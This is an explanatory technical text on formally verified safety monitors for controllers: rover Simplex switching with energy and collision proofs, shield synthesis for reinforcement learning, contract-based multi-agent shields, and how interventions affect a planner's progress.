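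Only the last term, (1 + ε)*FE*, depends on navigation's guarantee. Mission planning can measure how much energy the rover has used since leaving the station, but it cannot determine by itself how much the return will take. Its contract assumes a bound on that energy, which navigation's contract guarantees. Navigation in turn assumes *A*<sub>P</sub>, which the third component guarantees. The designer of mission planning's switch doesn't need to know how navigation retraces a route, and navigation's designer can replace the method as long as the new one satisfies the same bound.

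In the simulation, the rover passed a power station, reached its first target and set off for the second. It turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. A station it had not yet discovered was about 60 centimetres from the turning point in a straight line, but the rover had no map, so it had to return to the one it had passed.

A remainder of 0.07 looks alarmingly small, but it is compatible with the proof. Let *B* and *FE* be the values at the last decision to continue, so that *B* > 5.588 + *FE*, and let *e* be the energy used in the period that followed. At the end of that period, the battery holds *B* − *e*, and the way back costs 1.524 + *FE* + *e*. What remains on arrival is

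*B* − *e* − (1.524 + *FE* + *e*) > 5.588 − 1.524 − 2*e* = 4.064 − 2*e*.

Since *e* is at most 2.032, the right-hand side is never negative, and the rover always arrives with some charge. If the last forward period uses nearly the maximum, the remainder can be close to zero. A remainder of 0.07 requires *e* to be more than 1.997.

That value is a little strange, because by the paper's power formula, driving straight at top speed uses only about 1.48 units in a period. To use 1.997, the rover would have had to turn at nearly its top rate for the full 0.2 seconds, in the middle of a trip to a target. Or the return trip may have used about a unit more than the formula assumes, in which case the allowance for a worst-case last period covered the difference.

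### Why both components must switch together

Mission planning's fallback cannot return the rover to the station by itself, because it only sets the station as the new target. The rover must also get there within the energy bound, which only navigation's fallback guarantees. The two switches must therefore act together, which Phan and colleagues call coordinated switching.

When mission planning switches controllers, a direct signal from its switch to navigation's forces navigation to switch too. The signal is needed because navigation's energy guarantee is an implication that begins "if *ctlr* = BC". While mission planning uses its ordinary controller, this condition is false, so the guarantee holds however much energy navigation wastes. Once mission planning switches, the condition becomes true, and navigation's ordinary controller may break the contract without having changed its behavior.

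If only mission planning switched, navigation's ordinary controller would steer straight for the station, over ground the rover might never have crossed. If an obstacle blocked the way, the controller's collision-avoidance routine would stop the rover, and its battery would run down. A detour would not help in the simulated case, where retracing the route left only 0.07 units to spare. If only navigation switched, the rover would return along its old route while mission planning still had the next target as its goal. The rover would not hit anything but would make no progress.

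The 5.588 units in the formula are enough only if navigation reacts as soon as *ctlr* changes. Mission planning's period is a multiple of navigation's, so navigation always runs in the tick when that happens. It runs after mission planning, so it reads the new value immediately. If it reacted one of its own periods later, the rover could spend an extra 1.016 units driving forward and another 1.016 coming back.

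The drone built by Desai and colleagues does not need this coordination, although its software is also divided into modules, with separate monitors for planning, battery and motion. When its battery runs low, the drone abandons the mission and lands, so the monitor does not have to bound the energy needed to fly back to a charger. This coordination can also extend to components with more than two modes. A component that enters one mode may require another component to enter a matching mode, because it relies on the guarantee that the matching mode provides.

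### The proof that the battery lasts

The proof of energy safety shows that if *B* > *E* holds at one planning decision, it holds at the next. The rover starts at a power station, which establishes the base case of the induction. The proof has four cases.

1. The rover is returning and continues to return. The energy it uses reduces the battery charge and the cost of the remaining route by the same amount, so the charge still exceeds the cost.
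2. The rover is driving forward and continues. The switch has just found that *B* exceeds all four terms of the threshold. The next period uses at most *E*<sub>MP</sub>, and what is left covers the half-turn, the new stretch and the old route.
3. The rover switches from driving forward to returning. *E* already includes the half-turn, and after the turn the first case applies.
4. The rover has been returning and goes forward again. The switch permits this only if the battery is above the threshold, so the second case applies.

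If the rover discovers a new station on the way, the cost of getting back can only fall.

The second case has a small gap. It uses the bound *BE* ≤ (1 + ε)*FE* while the rover is still driving forward, but the contracts guarantee the bound only when *ctlr* = BC. A simple repair is for navigation to guarantee at all times that its fallback *would* need at most (1 + ε)*FE* of energy to retrace the recorded route. This guarantee concerns the route and the fallback, so it can hold while another controller is driving. Coordinated switching is still needed to ensure that the fallback takes control when mission planning relies on it.

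If the rover retraces its path exactly, navigation's part of the proof is short. The rover drives back at the same speeds and turning rates as on the way out, with the turns mirrored, so the left and right wheels swap roles. The power formula is the same for both wheels, so the way back uses as much energy as the way out. Applying the one-directional proof rule twice then combines the results. The inner loop and rover guarantee *A*<sub>P</sub>, so navigation running with them guarantees the energy bound. With that bound, mission planning guarantees that the battery lasts. Data flow in a loop, from mission planning down to the wheels and back through the sensors, but the guarantees depend on one another in only one direction.

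### The proof that the rover never collides

Navigation alone is responsible for avoiding obstacles, so the proof does not depend on which targets mission planning chooses. Navigation's ordinary controller contains a smaller Simplex pair, whose fallback stops the rover. The group took this pair from *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, an earlier paper by Phan, Yang and colleagues.

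At 0.8 metres per second, the rover can travel at most eight centimetres between two navigation decisions. Its inner switch must therefore establish that there is no obstacle within that distance of the rover. The rover's eight sensors each cover only five degrees, with gaps of 40 degrees between them, so they could miss a thin pole. The proof excludes such poles by assuming that obstacles have flat sides of at least a known length and corners no sharper than a known angle α.

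Suppose two neighbouring sensors detect the sides of an obstacle at points *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and its corner lies hidden between them. Seen from that corner, the line from *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>2</sub> spans an angle of at least α. By a standard result of geometry, the corner must then lie in a region bounded by circular arcs through *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>. If this region does not touch the disk, the rover can't reach the corner before the next decision. When a sensor detects nothing nearby, the calculation places its point at the minimum side length. In two simulated worst cases, the switch stopped the rover just before an obstacle entered the disk, so the test is not much stricter than it has to be.

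Navigation's fallback needs a separate argument, because the inner pair is not active while the rover retraces its route. The rover has already driven that route without a collision, and the obstacles have not moved, so retracing it will not cause a collision either. Both of navigation's controllers therefore keep the rover clear of obstacles as long as *A*<sub>P</sub> and the assumptions about obstacles hold.

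### Finishing the mission by a deadline

Both proofs hold even if the rover never visits a target. Phan and colleagues therefore add a second design, which guarantees that the rover visits all its targets within a fixed time. The deadline makes this a safety property, so a switch can detect when a violation is near.

In this design, the rover has a map of all targets and obstacles. Mission planning has an unverified controller that may add intermediate points to improve the route, and a fallback that sends the rover to the remaining targets one after another. Navigation's fallback plans a collision-free path on the map with A\* search and moves the rover only by turning on the spot or driving straight at constant speed. These movements are simple enough that an upper bound *tu*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>) on the travel time between any two points can be calculated.

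Mission planning guarantees that the time needed for the remaining targets is less than the time left. It assumes that, if *ctlr* = BC, the rover takes at most *tu*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>) to travel between any two points *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. Navigation guarantees this bound only when its fallback is driving, so the two components must switch together here too.

At each decision, the switch calculates where the rover could be after the next period and finds the position from which finishing would take longest. Suppose 60 seconds remain and finishing from that position could take 59.9 seconds. After another 0.2-second period, only 59.8 seconds would remain, so the fallbacks take over now. The proof has the same structure as the one for energy and requires that the fallbacks could meet the deadline from the start. The paper outlines this proof but reports no experiment.

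This design also assumes that the battery lasts for the whole mission. Without that assumption, time and energy could both run short. No switch could then satisfy both contracts, because the fallback drives on to the next target when time is short but back to a station when energy is short. A combined design would need one fallback whose time bound includes trips to recharge.

### What the idealisations would cost to remove

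The experiment sets ε to zero, which means the rover retraces its route perfectly. Allowing for errors reduces its range. With ε = 0, a rover that leaves a station with 100 units can use 94.412/2, or about 47.2 units, before it has to turn back. With ε = 0.1, it can use 94.412/2.1, or about 45. A hill reduces the range further, because power then depends on more than wheel speed. If the rover drove downhill and the climb back took twice the energy, ε would have to be 1 and the rover could use only 31.5 units before turning back. Errors also affect collisions. Because the return path would only be close to the original one, the rover would have to keep an extra distance from obstacles on the way out, at least as large as the tracking error.

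In a longer version of the collision-avoidance paper, Phan and colleagues calculate how much real braking and moving obstacles increase the radius of the disk. Braking from speed *v* at a deceleration *b* adds *v*²/(2*b*). They use 30 m/s² for *b*, about three times the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary wheels on a floor can deliver. The rover with the neural controller brakes at 1.6 m/s². If obstacles can move at up to *V*, the radius grows by a further *V* times the sum of the decision period and the braking time.

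A larger disk also requires larger obstacles, because a hidden corner must not reach into it. The table applies their formulas to the rover at its top speed, with braking at 1.6 m/s² and square-cornered obstacles.

| What the switch allows for | Radius of the disk | Shortest permitted obstacle side |
|---|---|---|
| Instant stopping, stationary obstacles | 0.08 m | 0.17 m |
| Real braking, stationary obstacles | 0.28 m | 0.58 m |
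| Real braking, obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 1.82 m |

This rover cannot satisfy the last row because its sensors reach only 0.8 metres. It would have to slow to about 0.34 metres per second, less than half its top speed, or carry more sensors to narrow the gaps. Even then, the guarantee is only that the rover will be standing still if something hits it. The switch must also allow for others' reaction time and braking distance to leave them enough room to avoid the rover.

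Moving obstacles are a more serious problem for the energy proof, and allowing for extra distance does not solve it. If someone leaves a box on the recorded route after the rover has passed, the fallback can no longer retrace that route, and navigation cannot meet its guarantee for any value of ε chosen in advance. The rover would need a known alternative route and enough reserve charge to use it.

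## Computing monitors from contracts

Phan and colleagues worked out the rover's switching conditions by hand, and a rover with different motors or rules would require repeating the work. An algorithm can do this work instead if engineers supply the safety property and a finite model of the planner's surroundings. The resulting monitor, called a shield, permits an action only if some way of staying safe remains afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the construction for controllers that learn by trial and error.

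### From a property to a list of permitted actions

The construction has four steps.

1. Turn the safety property into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the property.
2. Describe the environment with another automaton, which lists what can happen after each action. It may list outcomes that never occur in reality, but it must not leave out any that do.
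3. Combine the two into a game. In each state the planner picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome the model allows. The planner loses if the property's automaton enters its error state.
4. Remove the error states. Then remove every state in which each action has at least one outcome among the removed states, and repeat this until nothing changes.

In symbols, *W*<sub>0</sub> contains all states except the error states, and

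*W*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = { *s* ∈ *W*<sub>*k*</sub> : some action in *s* has all its outcomes in *W*<sub>*k*</sub> }.

The model is finite, so the sequence stops shrinking at some set *W*. In each state of *W*, the shield permits exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in *W*. Every state in *W* has at least one such action, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed the state.

A model with five states is small enough to solve by hand. A car approaching a parked lorry is either far or close, and either fast or slow, where "slow" includes standing still. The table lists the possible outcomes of each action.

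| State | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, slow | Far, fast | Far, slow or Close, slow | Far, slow |
| Far, fast | Close, fast | Close, fast | Close, slow on a dry road, Close, fast on a wet one |
| Close, fast | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Close, slow | Collision | Collision | Close, slow |
| Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |

The algorithm first removes "Collision", then "Close, fast", since every action there ends in a collision. It then removes "Far, fast", because accelerating and holding speed both lead to "Close, fast", and so does braking if the road is wet. The other two states stay because the car can brake in both. The shield therefore permits holding speed or braking in "Far, slow" and only braking in "Close, slow". It forbids accelerating in "Far, slow", three steps before any collision could happen.

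Leaving the wet road out of the model changes one entry in the table. "Far, fast" is then kept, with braking as its only permitted action, so the car may accelerate in "Far, slow".

*W* contains every state of the model from which some controller could keep the car safe, whereas the recoverable states in the Simplex loop depend on a particular fallback controller. The algorithm also supplies a fallback controller, since any rule that always picks a permitted action can serve as one.

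The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the property needs its own automaton. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank, which must not overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the model has to record how long ago the valve last moved. The combined model has 602 states, roughly a hundred water levels for each recent history of the valve. The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the controller is supposed to minimize.

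### The model as the assumption

In contract terms, the environment model is the assumption *A* and the safety property is the guarantee *G*. Alshiekh and colleagues count a run of the game as won for the controller if the property holds or the environment does something outside the model. This winning condition is the guarantee of the saturated contract, *G* ∪ ¬*A*. Without the second case, the controller would also have to win against environments that the model excludes.

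Under this rule, if a burst pipe adds 3 litres in one second, the run leaves the model and counts as a win for the controller, so the shield permits every action from then on. A real tank would therefore need a separate check for such events and a cautious default.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did next. The planner's contract needs this guarantee from the monitor, and the construction provides it. However, the guarantee is relative to the model, so the shield from the five-state table forbids accelerating even on a road that never gets wet, and this still counts as necessary under the proof.

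### Training the planner with the shield active

A shield can act before the planner chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing a proposed action with another if it is unsafe. Replacement works for a planner whose weights no longer change, while a list requires a learning algorithm that accepts one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that provides both kinds of shield. Its users can choose to replace an unsafe action with a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the planner rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the planner submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

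If the model is right, keeping the shield active during training lets the planner explore without violating the property. When the shield replaces a proposal, developers can penalize the proposal, which discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy makes none. They can instead credit the proposal with the reward of the action that replaced it, but then the planner never needs to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Under either rule, the shield has to stay in place after training.

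A planner trained this way has experience only with the monitor that its contract assumes. If engineers later install a stricter shield, the new shield's safety proof holds immediately, but the planner may be worse at reaching its goals.

### Why separate shields permit less

A single shield needs access to every component's next action. When several robots each have their own planner and cannot exchange messages in time, each robot needs its own shield, and these separate shields can block useful behavior that a single shield would allow.

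Suppose two cars stand at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each chooses 1 (drive on) or 0 (wait) without knowing the other's choice, and only (1,1) is unsafe. A single shield controlling both cars would permit the other three pairs. If each car may take only those actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, so both must wait at (0,0).

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) motivates its method with an example in which two cars each choose 0 or 1, and the team reward is highest for (1,0). If car 2 promises to choose 0, both choices become safe for car 1.

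| Arrangement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| One shield for both cars | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Independent permissions | (0,0) |
| Car 2 promises 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Car 1 promises 0 | (0,0), (0,1) |

No promise can restore all three pairs, because separate permissions allow every combination of their members. If each car may sometimes choose 1 in this state, (1,1) is possible too. The contract therefore determines which safe behavior remains allowed. Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method by Melcer and others that starts from one safe pair and enlarges each component's permissions as long as every combination is still safe. On the bridge, that method would also end with two pairs, but which two would depend on the starting pair.

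### Promises in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) order the components and let each rely only on the guarantees of earlier ones, which avoids circular reasoning.

For component *i*, the method restricts the model to behavior in which components 1 to *i* − 1 satisfy their guarantees. It then computes an ordinary shield from only the variables that component *i* observes. An observation counts as safe only if every full state consistent with it is safe. If the shields leave at least one joint action in every state, together they enforce all the guarantees. The proof takes the shields in order, since the first relies on no other component's guarantees and each later one covers everything the earlier shields permit.

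The main example is a line of ten cars, in which each of the nine controlled cars must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the one in front. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both are damaged and stop, and the middle car can no longer control the gap ahead. The order therefore starts with the last car, which guarantees that it will not hit the car in front. That car relies on this guarantee to make its own.

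Separate shields for the individual cars are much faster to compute than a single shield for all of them. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use it.

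In a simulated chemical plant with ten storage units, the contracts needed guarantees beyond the safety property. The property requires only that units 9 and 10 never run empty, because they supply the consumers. Unit 9 cannot ensure this alone, since its outside supplier delivers less than its consumers might draw. The researchers therefore required every unit to guarantee that it would not run empty, starting with units 1 to 3. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

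The promises also make training easier, because they remove some of the effects that components have on one another. Once the suppliers can't run empty, units 9 and 10 can learn regardless of how the suppliers behave. Training starts with units 9 and 10 and works back to unit 1, the reverse of the proof's order. The resulting cost was 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy controlling all the units and 291 for the best policy from a standard multi-agent method without a shield.

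For the cars, where the goal is to minimize the sum of the gaps, the same procedure reached 26,435. The best unshielded policy reached 16,854 by driving so close that it risked crashes. The comparison gives an idea of how much guaranteeing safety increases the sum here, although the unshielded results varied widely between runs and were often far worse.

### Mutual promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues drop the fixed order. Their contract is a tuple with one guarantee per component, and each component may rely on the guarantees of all the others. The algorithm checks the whole tuple at once.

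1. Check that the promises together imply the global safety property.
2. Turn each promise into an automaton, and combine all of these with the environment model. A state now records the state of the world and how each promise stands.
3. Remove every state in which some promise is broken.
4. Look for separate permissions, at least one action per component, such that every combination leads only to remaining states. Remove each state that has none, and repeat until nothing changes.
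5. Certify the contract if the starting state is still there. In each remaining state, choose a large set of such permissions and give each component its own part.

The result is a greatest fixed point, the largest set of states that satisfies the condition in step 4. The soundness theorem states that if the contract is certified and every component always chooses from its own permitted actions, then the run never leaves this set, and every promise and the global property hold. The proof is by induction over time. Certification ensures that the starting state is in the set, and from any state in the set, every combination of permitted actions leads to a state in the set.

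The theorem requires a model that includes every possible outcome and assigns the correct truth value to every statement in the promises. Each component must also be able to work out its own permissions from what it observes. The circularity is harmless because the algorithm tests all the promises against the same joint actions and never assumes one to prove another.

Certifying this safety takes as much computation as building one central shield for all the promises, on a state space enlarged by those promises. A single joint action already counts as a set of separate permissions, so step 4 keeps a state exactly when at least one joint action keeps the run inside the set. A central shield would keep the same states. Only the execution is divided among the components, despite the word "compositional" in the title. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this larger computation by computing each shield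 from a few variables.

The experiments cover six environments and 15 algorithm variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. The default environments have two or three learning agents each.

| Environment | Safety property | Could independent shields enforce it? | Contracts tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps stay within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
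| Flatland (trains) | No train is deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to load food fails | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (routing) | Reserved routes stay clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Unloaded robots make way for loaded ones | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can return until it reaches the goal | No | 2 | 1 |

Where independent shields existed, the contracts led to higher rewards, close to those of a shielded controller that chooses all the actions centrally. The paper reports learning curves from three runs per setting, so small differences between the curves mean little.

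The effect of the promises is clearer in the environments without independent shields. In Connector, the owner of a reserved route cannot force another agent off it, so no shield for the owner alone can keep the route clear. In RWARE, whether a robot in the way may stay for one more step depends on what the loaded robot behind it does in the same step. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner passes through. Either holder could step off at any time, so the substitute shield used for comparison kept the runner away from the doors. In the certified contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

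The Pressure Plate contract does not need mutual promises, because the holders can stay where they are whatever the runner does. They could therefore come first in an order like the one Brorholt and colleagues use. In RWARE, none of the contracts that the researchers kept was stricter than the safety property itself, so the improvement came from checking joint actions together rather than from extra commitments. Mutual certification is convenient because nobody has to find an order, but these two cases give little evidence that an order would have failed.

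### Choosing among certified contracts by reward

Several contracts may guarantee the same property but lead to very different behavior, as the two promises at the bridge do. Adalat and colleagues collect the certified contracts in a library before training and use the rewards to choose among them. They treat this choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards.

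The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the program records the average team reward. After trying every contract once, it always picks the contract with the highest value of

average reward + β √(log(1 + *N*) / *N*<sub>*C*</sub>),

where *N*<sub>*C*</sub> is the number of blocks spent on contract *C* and *N* is the total, taken as at least 1. Suppose one contract has averaged 5.0 over nine blocks and another 4.5 in a single block. With β = 1 they score about 5.5 and 6.0, so the program gives the less familiar contract another try. Because the agents keep improving, old results become misleading, and each new block reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%.

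Every contract in the library is certified, so the choice of contract affects only the reward. The program may switch contracts only when an episode ends and the environment returns to a starting state. Adalat and colleagues prove that if the library contains a contract that permits the best safe policy, the best result over all contracts equals that policy's reward, but they do not prove that the program finds it.

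A stricter contract can be better than the one that permits the most actions because it can make coordination easier to learn, as when one car always gives way at the bridge. Choosing contracts during training took hardly any extra time, not counting the time needed to build the library.

### One planner and one monitor

Both studies concern several learning agents that act at the same time. One planner with one monitor is usually simpler, because the monitor reads the proposal before anything moves. If car 2 at the bridge could see car 1's choice, it would need only the rule "wait if the other drives", and all three safe pairs would remain. A monitor that checks each proposal after the planner makes it can therefore use a single shield without ruling out any safe action. The difficulty returns when one machine contains several planners with separate monitors, as the rover does.

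The way these methods enforce a learned component's guarantees does also work for planners. The shield in car 2 makes the car wait by removing the other option, just as the limiter behind a planner removes excessive acceleration, so nobody has to prove that the network has learned to wait. A planner without a specification can therefore have reliable guarantees, provided that removing actions is enough to enforce them. Both methods cover only safety properties, which exclude the planner's main guarantee, that the car eventually arrives.

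Selection by reward could also be useful for a single car. Engineers could certify one monitor that does not restrict acceleration but brakes early, and another that forbids acceleration near the lorry but lets the planner keep control for longer. They could then train with each to find out which gives the better ride. Switching monitors while driving is harder, because a moving car does not return to a starting state. In the five-state model, replacing the dry-road shield with the wet-road shield is safe in "Far, slow" but not in "Far, fast", where the wet-road shield has no safe action. The system would have to check that the current state belongs to the new shield's set before it switches.

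### What the computation needs

Every guarantee so far depends on a finite model that omits nothing relevant to safety. TempestPy removes much of the programming work, but Pranger and Könighofer state that the user must still specify the model. The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, for example by rounding a distance to a grid value. If this function is wrong, the shield looks up the permissions for the wrong state. Pranger and Könighofer's tools can generate the model for a family of grid worlds from the definition of the environment, but a real road has no such definition.

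*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes shields for continuous states from data. It alternates between collecting data to enlarge the safe set and collecting data to certify the enlarged set, which it accepts only if certification succeeds. This reduces the need for a hand-written model, but the method needs an initial shield, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

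Model size is often the tighter limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) notes that the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. To reduce it, the paper divides the state space among several shields and passes each agent from one shield to the next at the borders. Brorholt and colleagues object that this saves little computation unless few agents ever meet.

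Limits on speed or acceleration enlarge the model even for a single vehicle. A speed limit involves two successive positions and an acceleration limit involves three, so a shield that knows only the current position can't enforce either. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields for such limits, including limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They prove that a shield for a limit involving *k* + 1 successive positions may need to remember as many as *k* of them. With |*S*| positions and |*A*| actions, the computing time grows as |*S*|<sup>*k*+1</sup> · |*A*|. For 1,000 positions and five actions, that is about 5 million operations for a speed limit, 5 billion for acceleration and 5 trillion for jerk.

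The actual computation can be much smaller, because a vehicle can reach only a few positions from any given one. If it can reach at most ten, the figure for jerk falls to about 5 million. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by first discarding positions from which the car cannot avoid the wall, then speeds that are too high, and only then examining acceleration. On a grid of about 57,000 positions, the early steps discarded almost 90% of the candidates. The whole process took 19 seconds and 956 megabytes, while solving all the limits at once took 48 seconds and 2,465 megabytes. On a slightly larger grid with higher speeds and looser limits, the early steps discarded none, and every method exceeded the 60-second time limit. The approach therefore helps most when the simple limits are strict.

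People also still have to supply the promises. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues search automatically, but only among short formulas built from statements that someone has defined in advance, such as whether a robot has made way in the queue. For the car platoon, 22 of 12,001 candidates passed. The search cannot find a contract that needs a statement missing from the list.

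Finally, each component must observe enough to know which actions it is permitted to take. The runner in Pressure Plate has to know which doors are open, but it doesn't need to know what the holders may do next. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests local shields for agents that each observe only part of the state. With the best of these shields, the agents often reached the targets and never collided. When observations leave several states possible, a shield can permit only the actions that are safe in all of them. If the sensors of the car in the five-state model could not tell "far" from "close", its shield would have to forbid holding speed whenever the car was slow, leaving braking as the only permitted action. The car would then never approach the lorry.

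## Progress when the monitor intervenes

A monitor can intervene correctly every time and still prevent the car from making progress. Suppose a parked car narrows a street. The planner, trained on human driving, proposes to pass with 80 centimetres to spare. The monitor requires one metre in case a door opens, so it rejects the path, and the fallback controller brakes to a standstill. The stopped car is well inside the recoverable states, so the monitor returns control to the planner. If the planner is a network with fixed weights and no memory, it proposes the same path after each stop because its input is the same. The monitor intervenes again, and the cycle repeats until someone moves the parked car.

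The planner's contract guarantees that the planner will arrive as long as all interventions are justified, so the planner is at fault here. Without a deadline, however, no finite test can show this fault.

### A contract for rejected proposals

A more useful contract adds conditions that can fail at a definite moment. For the parked car, they could read as follows:

- The monitor tests a whole manoeuvre before the car starts it and rejects it only if the clearance is under one metre. It interrupts an accepted manoeuvre only if the scene changes.
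- Within five seconds of a rejection, the car stands at a place from which an acceptable manoeuvre is still possible. The monitor has returned control and reported which manoeuvre it rejected.
- The planner chooses from a list of six manoeuvres, such as three clearances at two speeds each. At least one of them passes the test if the gap is wide enough, and the planner does not repeat a rejected one while the scene stays the same.

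At most five manoeuvres on the list can fail, so the monitor accepts one within 25 seconds, not counting computing time. If no manoeuvre takes longer than ten seconds, the car is past the obstacle within 35 seconds. The time limit turns progress into a safety property, as the rover's mission deadline does.

The condition on where the car stops is easy to overlook because "recoverable" refers only to safety. A car stopped ten centimetres behind the parked car is safe but can't steer around it without reversing. If every failed attempt brought the car a little closer, the interventions would eventually make the pass impossible.

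The contract also needs an assumption about the street. When a passing cyclist changes the scene, the planner may try its rejected manoeuvres again. With a steady stream of cyclists this could go on forever, so the 35 seconds count only from the last change.

A small program between the planner and the monitor can stop any network from proposing a rejected manoeuvre again, by recording each rejection and removing that manoeuvre from the planner's options. If the planner instead ranks all six manoeuvres in advance, as with Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, the car need not stop at all. Neither arrangement guarantees that the list contains an acceptable manoeuvre. Somebody has to ensure that by hand, which is feasible for a parked car but much harder for a busy junction.

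### Why interventions can void the planner's promise

Developers often measure a planner's success without the monitor. Suppose the planner completes 99% of its test trips this way. Adding the monitor can change the outcome only on trips where it intervenes. If those trips are a share *q* of the total, the success rate with the monitor is at least 99% − *q*, or 94% for *q* = 5%.

This bound soon becomes useless as runs get longer. On Corsi and colleagues' indoor robot, the monitor replaced 1.13% of the SmolVLA model's actions. If these replacements were independent, 68% of 100-step runs would contain at least one. Replacements probably cluster, which would lower that share, but it could still be large.

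On the trips with interventions, the planner has to continue from states that were rare in its training data. For example, the car may be standing at an angle, half out of its lane, where a human driver would seldom have stopped. The planner's measured success rate is weak evidence of how well it will perform from such states.

The indoor robot's 12-percentage-point drop in success is evidence that interventions can hinder progress, but it does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar states, because the replacement actions may also have led the robot away from its goal. Developers could separate the two effects by running the planner without a monitor from the states where interventions left the robot, and comparing its success with that from ordinary states.

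Filters that alter commands cause a further problem for a planner that predicts the vehicle's motion. Its predictions rely on the vehicle following a plan with a known accuracy. A filter that changes the motor commands also changes that accuracy, so engineers can no longer analyse the planner and the controller below it separately. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the intervention to the target that the controller follows and leaves the controller unchanged.

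### Safety by invariance, progress by refinement

In their framework, the planner works in discrete time and sets a new target every *T*<sub>s</sub> seconds, while the controller below it acts continuously. A reference governor between them serves as the monitor. It gives the controller a moving target that approaches the planner's target only as fast as is safe.

| | Planner | Controller with governor |
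|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Its last prediction was wrong by at most ε<sub>E</sub> | Disturbances stay within known bounds, and successive targets differ by at most *r̄* |
| Guarantees | Successive targets differ by at most *r̄*, and after *k* steps the distance to the goal is at most β(*d*<sub>0</sub>, *k*) + ε<sub>T</sub> | The state stays within its safety limits at all times, and is within ε<sub>L</sub> of the target by the next planning step |

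Here *d*<sub>0</sub> is the initial distance to the goal, and β shrinks to zero as *k* grows. The remainder ε<sub>T</sub> depends on the prediction error ε<sub>E</sub>.

The safety guarantee depends on keeping *V*, a measure of the tracking error, from exceeding Γ. Γ is the largest value of *V* at which the state is sure to stay within every limit, given the governor's current target. The governor moves this target at a speed proportional to Γ − *V* and stops it when *V* equals Γ. Γ then stays constant while the controller reduces *V*, provided that the disturbances are within bounds. *V* therefore never exceeds Γ, whatever target the planner sets, so safety does not depend on the limit *r̄* on successive targets.

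Progress depends on both components. The planner is an optimizer, and the paper's proof uses the cost *J* of the best plan from the current state. Each step lowers *J* by an amount that grows with the distance to the goal, while a prediction error can raise it by at most a constant times ε<sub>E</sub>. The state therefore approaches the goal until the two effects balance. In the paper's case study, the remaining distance ε<sub>T</sub> grows with the square root of ε<sub>E</sub>, so halving it requires a prediction error one quarter as large.

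Two refinement conditions connect the contracts. The planner's guarantee about successive targets must imply the controller's assumption about them, and the controller's tracking guarantee must imply the planner's assumption about its prediction error. *T*<sub>s</sub> must also be at least as long as the controller needs to settle. By the theorem, the system stays safe and gets within a chosen tolerance of the goal if both components satisfy their contracts, these conditions hold, the system starts in a suitable state, and the planner can always solve its optimization problem. The tolerance must be larger than ε<sub>T</sub>.

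At first sight the contracts look circular, since each component relies on the other. The order of events resolves this:

1. The planner sets its target from a measurement at the start of the interval. It enforces the limit *r̄* as a constraint of its optimization, without relying on the controller's accuracy in the coming interval.
2. The controller tracks this target until the interval ends.
3. Its accuracy at that moment bounds the planner's prediction error.
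4. The planner's next promise about the distance relies on the prediction errors up to then.

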